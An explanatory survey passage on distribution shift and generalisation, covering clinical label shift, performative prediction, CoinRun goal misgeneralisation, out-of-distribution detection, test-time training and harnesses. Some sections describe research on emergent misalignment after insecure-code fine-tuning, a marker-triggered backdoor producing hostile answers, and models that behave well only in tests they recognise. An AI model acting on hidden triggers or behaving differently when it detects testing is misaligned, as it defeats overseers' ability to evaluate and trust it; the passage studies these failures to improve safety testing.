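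The researchers looked at the tenth of patients with the highest scores each year. Of those flagged at the end of 2016, 18.3% went to hospital or died within the period. Of those flagged at the end of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 14.3% did. This drop added about 18,000 false alarms. Performance had barely changed before the pandemic.

Most of the decline looks like label shift. In both years, the model flagged about a tenth of patients, and that tenth included about 48% of everyone who was later hospitalized or died. But the share of all patients with these outcomes fell by 21%, from 3.76% to 2.97%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell by 22%. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the decline.

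More records from 2016 would not have helped, because they predate the pandemic and contain no data on how people used hospitals during it.

### When people respond to the model

A model can also change the distribution of the data it meets. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. The data distribution after release then depends on the model's parameters. The developer can retrain on the new data, but releasing the retrained model changes the data again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that throughout this cycle, the model in use may never be the best one for the current data.

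Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, found a feedback loop in the Zestimate, the property website Zillow's automatic estimate of a home's value. The Zestimate affects listing and selling outcomes, then updates in response to them. If an estimate is $10,000 too high and this raises the sale price by $3,000, an update based on that sale will be $3,000 too high, and the next will be $900 too high. The error shrinks because each estimate shifts the sale price by less than its own error; if it shifted the price by more, the error would grow. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, disturbances died out. Perdomo and colleagues derive general conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

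In medicine, acting on a model's correct warning can make the warning look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond by giving fluids and blood pressure stays up, the records show a false alarm. Retraining on these records could teach the model that such patients are safe without treatment. Withholding warnings for some patients at random would give data unaffected by the warnings, but as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes, it could put those patients at risk.

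People can change their behavior within weeks in response to published findings. In early 2024, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in more than a million scientific abstracts and found that "delve" and several others became rarer from April 2024. Use of "significant", a common word that arouses less suspicion, kept rising. Someone building a detector of machine-written text could not have collected the later abstracts in advance, because authors changed their wording in response to the earlier findings.

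### An agent that learned the wrong goal

A trained agent can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen set. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

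The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor the intended goal.

Success rates can hide this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. A baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, got it 55.5% of the time, so the first agent's score is little evidence that it had partly learned the right goal.

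Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. The incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55.5% of the time, it loses less than 1% of the total reward by ignoring it in 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

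The gap was therefore very easy to cover once someone knew what was missing. The 100,000 ordinary levels varied in many ways, but none of that variation separated the two goals. The researchers could add the right levels because they had designed the ambiguity, but the developer of a general-purpose agent has no list of the goals that happen to coincide in training.

The required amount also depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a way to make better use of rare examples. Training favours levels with high *regret*, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, instead of sampling levels at random. An agent with the wrong goal has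 high regret on the levels that reveal its mistake. In one maze task, this method produced the right goal when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals, too few for random sampling to work. The method still needs some such levels and a score that reflects the intended goal.

### When added data has wider effects

Filling a gap in a language model's training data can also change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The original model almost never gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, but after this training it did so about 20% of the time, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans.

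In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The assistant wrote the same code, but the broad change in behaviour did not appear. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as how to write it. Secret sabotage plausibly suits a character who wishes the user harm, and training may have made the model more like that character in general.

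De Silva and colleagues found that badly proportioned data can harm the task it was meant to help. The insecure-code experiment showed that new data can also cause harm in areas that nobody had connected with it. A developer who patches one failure therefore has to test the model well beyond the patched area. Broad effects can also be desirable, since a developer who trains a model on examples of honest behaviour hopes it will also be honest in situations the examples don't cover.

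### Safety plans that depend on generalisation

Many plans for making AI systems safe rely on the hope that models will generalize to situations their training could not cover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people reward answers they can judge, and developers hope the model will behave as well when nobody can judge the answer. Another plan is to train one model to explain what another model's internal numbers mean. The explaining model has to be trained on questions whose answers people can verify by other means, but it would be most useful for questions where they can't.

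An informal principle, "no magic OOD", is that an alignment plan should avoid relying on unexplained out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. If the plan must rely on it, its author should argue that competing plans do so more, or test that generalization and understand it thoroughly.

One objection is that dismissing every plan with an out-of-distribution step would lead people to expect neural networks to hardly work at all. Next-token prediction is again the main precedent, and forecasts of AI capabilities often contain unexplained steps too. This is a good argument against a ban, but the principle already allows steps that researchers have tested. Testing those steps is the harder problem. Researchers can train a model on easy questions and check it on hard ones that experts can answer, but they then have to assume that the result carries over to questions that no expert can answer.

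A related argument is that models tend to correct errors in their capabilities but not errors in their goals. For example, a model might learn from its training data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. If it uses the rule in an engineering program, the program gives absurd results, so the model looks for the mistake and fixes it. A model might also learn to make users depend on it because raters accidentally rewarded this. It may notice the tendency, but the tendency doesn't make it fail at anything it is trying to do, so whether it changes depends on its existing goals.

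CoinRun fits this argument because running past the coin does not interfere with moving right. But capability errors correct themselves only if the system gets feedback and can use it. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is a capability error that survived years of self-play and searches of millions of positions per move. People can also correct a model's goals, as long as they keep supervising it and can recognise bad behaviour. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from text, so training may only need to connect that knowledge to their behaviour. The argument is strongest for a capable agent whose supervisors can't check its work, since it could satisfy them simply by understanding what they want to see.

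### Tests that a model recognises

A safety test samples a model's behaviour, and it predicts behaviour in real use only if the model treats tests and real use alike. Tests often have telltale features, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that detects these features can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

A model can behave better in tests than in use without planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in scenes that look like tests, the model can learn to use that resemblance as a cue to behave well. Betley and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain marker. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions only when the marker was present, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have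 found almost nothing wrong.

A large number of tests is much less informative if the model recognises most of them as tests. By the rule used for driving safety, 10,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. If the model recognises 99% of them, and its behaviour in those is uninformative about real use, the remaining 100 tests can establish only that the rate is below about 3%. Making the existing tests harder to recognise would help more than running ten times as many of the same kind.

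This calculation is pessimistic, because a model may behave as it normally would even when it recognises a likely test. But testers can't easily tell whether it has recognised one, because its output may not mention it. Replaying real requests makes ordinary tests more realistic, but it is less useful for rare, high-stakes situations. Few real examples exist to replay, and giving the model real power to do damage would defeat the purpose of the test.

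### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Widespread use makes even tiny failure rates matter. A model that produces ten billion outputs a day and fails once in a billion will fail about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. For catastrophic failures, an acceptable rate might be far too low to measure by testing.

The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate such rates from the structure of the network instead. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) consider a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They want to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D, which is the probability that the model's output is catastrophic.

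In one example, a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, or 32 years at a billion attempts per second. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million attempts in total.

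This shortcut works only if the conditions are known to be independent. If one unusual kind of input made all three true together, the probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Real networks are also far more complicated than three separate conditions. Neyman and colleagues expect that a full explanation could be as large as the network itself and incomprehensible to people, so they want an algorithm that can use it to calculate the probability. As of November 2025, they had reported progress on networks with random weights and on small trained networks with two layers, which are very far from a commercial language model.

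An accurate calculation would still depend on the detector, which a more capable model might fool, and on the choice of D. Neyman and colleagues would not fix D in advance. They start from a scheme in which one process searches for inputs that make a catastrophe more likely, while another trains the model to make it less likely. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, where finding attacks was the slow part. If an estimate could distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵, the search could use it to identify which changes to the inputs increase the danger, long before any sample produced a failure.

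## Recognising and adapting to unfamiliar inputs

Developers can't sample every situation in advance, so some unfamiliar inputs will reach any model after release. A system can detect such an input and hand it to a person, or gather more information before it answers. It can also try to learn the new task on the spot, or split the problem into parts that resemble its training data. The better these methods work, the less of the distribution the training data have to cover.

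### Scoring inputs for unfamiliarity

A detector scores each input and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Most detectors compute the score from a classifier already trained for its ordinary task.

A *confidence score* is calculated from the classifier's output. The simplest is the highest probability the classifier gives to any category. If a network outputs 55% cat and 45% dog, the score is 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags the picture as unfamiliar.

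A *feature-distance score* uses *h*, the list of numbers in the network's last internal layer. The detector stores the average list μ_c for the training pictures of each category *c*, and then computes

distance = the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all categories

where Σ records how much the numbers vary within a category. A gap of 5 counts as 25 in a direction where the training pictures have a standard deviation of 1, but only as 0.25 where it is 10.

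*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own categories. The paper tests this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, using feature distance to detect pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features fell among those of the cats. The detector ranked a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture from the training categories only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

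A network's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, which lowers the network's confidence even though the pictures are in-distribution. Networks also label some unfamiliar pictures with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, setting the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, and on average more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures passed too.

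Most users care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. If a network correctly labels an out-of-distribution sketch, the sketch needs no flag. In one of Li and colleagues' language tests, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and over 95% of the examples from a different dataset, SNLI, passed as familiar. SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so the model's confidence may have been justified for many of them.

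Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested how well different scores detect a classifier's mistakes and, separately, how well they detect out-of-distribution images. Simple confidence scores were best at detecting mistakes, but the best score for detecting out-of-distribution images depended on the network and the size of the shift. The geometry of a network's features was enough to predict a shortlist of good detectors, without any out-of-distribution data.

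Several obvious fixes need data that the training set lacks. Li and colleagues took a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines and added an "anything else" category, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Training a different network to be unsure about a broad set of other images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of categories it knew. Larger models with broader pretraining detect unfamiliar pictures better, but some of the error remained even in the largest model tested.

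### Abstaining and asking

Once a detector has flagged an input, the system can decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. Abstaining is worthwhile when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the alternative, such as having a person review the case. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a review costs $20, the system should send that person any case with more than a 2% chance of error. But the system has to estimate that chance, and a model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

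When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 40% of them but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 40 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Abstention also requires a safe alternative. A translation service can pass a document to a person, but a car that reaches an unfamiliar road closure at motorway speed still has to act.

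Gathering information can be better than abstaining. A sentiment classifier that reads "it doesn't run" could ask whether the product is software or mascara, since the phrase is a complaint about one and praise for the other. An unfamiliarity score would not trigger this question, because the phrase is familiar. Agents that play ARC-AGI-3 games learn the rules by trying moves. This works when a wrong move does little harm and the agent can start again, which is not true of surgery or bank transfers.

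### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital that is considering a model may have thousands of its own scans but no labels for them. Several methods try to predict the model's accuracy from the unlabelled scans alone. One of them, *average thresholded confidence*, works as follows:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled data from the original source. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.7.
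3. Count how many of the new scans exceed 0.7. If 75% do, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

The method assumes that the model's confidence falls as its accuracy falls. If a new scanner makes the model confidently wrong, the predicted accuracy will be far too high.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur or noise but generally failed on natural shifts such as a new camera location or a different population. Earlier studies had relied heavily on corruptions, which made the methods look better than they were.

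The hospital would do better to label a random sample. With 400 labelled scans, it could estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points, whatever the kind of shift. This costs far less than building a new training set, but it gives only an average and can miss a rare kind of scan.

Developers might also predict which situations are likely to make a model fail. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes a method that does this using the geometry of the model's features, without testing the model on examples of those situations. If the method proves reliable, it would help with one of the hardest parts of targeted data collection, knowing that a kind of case exists.

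### Learning from a few examples

In-context learning requires only a few worked examples in the prompt, but the model doesn't retain what it works out from them once the prompt is gone. The ability depends on broad earlier training, as Goddard and colleagues found with linear rules. *Compositional–ARC* (2025) applies a related idea to grid puzzles. The rules keep changing during training, so the model has to work out each one from the examples it is given.

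*Test-time training* goes further and changes the weights for each new task. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used it on the first version of ARC-AGI:

1. They started with a pretrained language model and trained it further on similar puzzles.
2. Given a new puzzle with, say, three solved examples, they hid the answer to one and treated the other two as the examples. Doing this with each in turn made three small practice puzzles.
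3. They rotated, reflected and otherwise altered the practice puzzles to make many more.
4. They trained a small set of added weights on this practice set for a short time.
5. The model solved several altered versions of the real puzzle, and the answers it gave most often won. They then discarded the added weights and started afresh on the next puzzle.

This raised accuracy up to sixfold, and a model with eight billion parameters solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes a similar system. An early version won a 2023 ARC competition, and the final version solved 58% of the private puzzles, the best score at the time.

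The procedure creates coverage around a single puzzle when the model has to solve it. Like all coverage, this depends on an assumption about what stays the same. If the hidden rule is "move every square to the left", a rotated copy follows a different rule. Practising on such copies helps only because the examples within each one all follow the same rule.

Test-time training also depends on earlier training. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, explains it as a shallow recombination of building blocks already in the pretrained weights. CompressARC, which had no pretraining, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The test-time training system's higher score fits this explanation, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

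Shirakami and Henderson (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Through Gradient Search in Nonparametric Latent Space*, keep the model's weights fixed and adjust its internal representation of the task until it accounts for the examples. Their method outperformed standard transformers on tasks that require new recombinations of what the model had learned. Leading ARC systems have moved towards agents that write and test programs, which is another way to search for a rule for each new task.

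### Keeping what a model has learned

A model would be more useful still if it kept these lessons, as a new employee does. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task damages performance on old ones. This can happen even in a model with two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1, so its weights are (1, 0). A new example requires (1, 1) to give 3. Gradient descent on this example raises both weights equally and stops at (2, 1). The model now gets the new example right, but it predicts 2 for the old input instead of 1.

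The model could fit both examples with the weights (1, 2), but training on the new example alone did not steer it towards them. Mixing in the old example would fix the problem, but the developer would then have to keep the old data and continue training on it.

Large models have the same problem. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) cites a 2026 finding that training transformers directly on long texts can harm their performance on tasks they had already learned. In the paper's own experiments, reinforcement learning on short tasks raised a model's average score over eight other benchmarks but lowered its score on three of them. Two of the drops were tiny, and the third, on CorpusQA, was from 48.4 to 45.5.

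Data from deployment is also poor training material. Few customers say whether an answer was right, and a correct warning can look like a false alarm if a doctor acts on it and prevents the harm. Some users might deliberately train the model to behave badly. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed its answers to unrelated questions, so a developer would need to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

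Current agents mostly avoid these problems by storing what they learn outside the weights. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) lists files as lasting memory among the common designs. A note in a file can't overwrite an old skill, and a person can read or delete it. But the agent has to find the right note later, and a note is a poor way to store a skill that takes practice.

Lessons held outside a model can be trained into its weights under controlled conditions. In *Harness-Zero*, Song (2026) started with specialised helper programs that improved an agent's work. A second agent, guided by those programs, corrected the first agent's actions, and the corrected records became training data. After training, average success without the helper programs rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the original model reached with them. This was a planned training run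 on corrected examples, which is still some way from learning safely from whatever users do.

### Splitting a problem into familiar parts

A *harness* is the program around a language model that controls what the model sees and carries out its actions. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* (July 2026), Zhang and Khattab argued that a good harness can do some of the generalising that developers usually leave to the network. They described current training as a "brute-force paradigm" of building ever more environments, which they said is needed largely because transformers are poor at combining what they have learned. A harness can instead split an unfamiliar task so that each call to the model looks familiar. They call such a task *locally in-distribution*.

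Their main example is the *Recursive Language Model* (RLM), which would count the emails that contain a complaint in a huge archive as follows:

1. The harness stores the archive as data in a programming environment and keeps it out of the prompt.
2. A "root" call to the model sees the question and writes a short program that cuts the archive into pieces.
3. The program calls the model again on each piece, with an empty history, and asks how many complaints it contains.
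4. The program adds the answers.

An archive 64 times as long makes the loop run more often, but each call still processes a short piece of text. A model given the whole archive in one prompt would be processing a length of text it was never trained on.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in their November paper with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, with and without harnesses, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The plain model often did better on the short versions, but its gains carried over poorly to the long ones. The RLM improved more slowly in training, but its results on the long versions rose almost as quickly as those on the short ones. Simpler harnesses were enough when a program alone could solve the task, but tasks that required judging every piece of text needed the extra calls to the model.

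Training also helped on new subjects when the same way of splitting applied. For example, a model trained to sort questions by type improved at identifying spam. In *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, Hurley (2026) reports that Ben Burtenshaw got a similar result with a smaller model.

In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) built sixty systems, each made of four modules that share a language model and exchange learned signals. Restricting what each module could read raised accuracy on new combinations of two or three operations by about 85 percentage points. This suggests that limiting what each module sees can push a system to learn reusable parts, although the experiment covered only one small artificial world.

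### When the split itself is unfamiliar

The root call still has to choose how to divide the task, and that choice can be as unfamiliar as the task itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight harder benchmarks that shared no obvious strategy with the six training tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, no added training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
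| RLM, reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM, imitation of worked solutions to synthetic tasks | – | 58.5 |

Training on the short tasks added only 2.4 points for the stronger model. The larger gains came from the synthetic tasks, which were modelled on the benchmarks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate portion of each benchmark's data, had it find a program that would solve that kind of problem, and asked it to build new tasks that had different content but could be solved by the same program. The rise from 46.1 to 58.5 therefore came largely from added coverage. The new data covered strategies, which are far fewer than the texts they apply to.

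Another experiment chained four tasks together, so that solving one revealed the next. The trained model solved these tasks individually 97.5% of the time, so it would finish about 90% of the chains if chaining made the tasks no harder. (This estimate is a little high, because the researchers had picked tasks on which the model did well.) It finished 55.2%. Hinting that it should pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, but training it on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%.

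Splitting a task can also give a wrong answer even when each part is solved correctly. In an example from Hurley, the task is to count the different people who sent emails. One batch has messages from Alice and Bob, and another has messages from Alice, Bob and Carol. Each call counts its batch correctly, but adding the counts gives five when there are only three people. Hurley tested whether RLM training makes this mistake more common and could not tell. The trained and untrained models double-counted equally often, but the difference in their accuracy shifted by about 40 points when only the random seed changed.

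*Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that harnesses specifying only the first steps of a task could succeed more often than ones that laid out the whole workflow. A harness can also introduce a distribution shift, because the model may have trained with different tools and formats. *How good is your harness?* found that on one coding benchmark the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model, and that some harnesses suited some models better than others. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) describes small sets of added weights that fit a model to a particular harness, which again requires more training.

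### Adapting or adding data

| Method | When the cost arises | Where it works best | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added coverage | Before release | Kinds of case that developers can foresee and collect | Nobody thought of the case |
| Abstaining | For each flagged input | Inputs that look unusual, with a safe alternative | The model is confident and wrong |
| In-context learning | For each prompt | New rules with reliable examples | The examples fit several rules |
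| Test-time training | For each task, with extra computation | New rules whose examples can be varied | The variations teach the wrong rule |
| Splitting the task | For each task, often with many calls | Longer inputs and new mixtures of known steps | The parts interact |

Whether to cover a kind of case or adapt to it depends on how often it occurs. If 100 expert examples cost $10,000 and having a person review each case costs $20, collecting the examples pays off after 500 cases. If a harness can handle each case for an extra $2, collecting them pays off only after 5,000. Coverage therefore makes more sense for common cases and adaptation for much of the long tail, so long as the system recognises the cases that need it.

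A harness can add cost without improving results. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an experiment in which Naresh Jain had coding agents build the same service ten times, with and without a harness of specifications and tests. GPT-6 Sol succeeded every time either way, but with the harness it used about 10.5 times as many tokens, which raised the cost of an attempt from $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model succeeded three times in ten without the harness and ten times in ten with it.

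Extra data can also be wasted. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give direct answers to problems made of several steps. The models were nearly perfect on familiar problems but failed badly on new combinations, even with more than ten million training examples. Results depended heavily on how finely the training data broke down the reasoning. Data that teach a model to take small steps can therefore help it solve new combinations when more direct answers do not, for much the same reason that a harness helps.

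None of these methods deals well with an opponent. Someone who can query the system can search for inputs that pass the detector, much as KataGo's attackers searched for positions it misjudged. A changed rule is also hard to detect because the inputs look the same as before. Once someone supplies new examples, in-context learning easily adapts to the new rule, and it takes less time and compute than retraining.

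All of these methods work better after broad training. Feature distances are more informative when the network has learned many features, and test-time training needs building blocks to recombine. A harness needs a model that can already write the program and handle the pieces. Without added training, the RLM harness raised the stronger Qwen model's average score from 30.5 to 46.1 but lowered the weaker model's from 22.6 to 15.3. Part of the stronger model's gain came from one benchmark whose inputs were far too long for any prompt.
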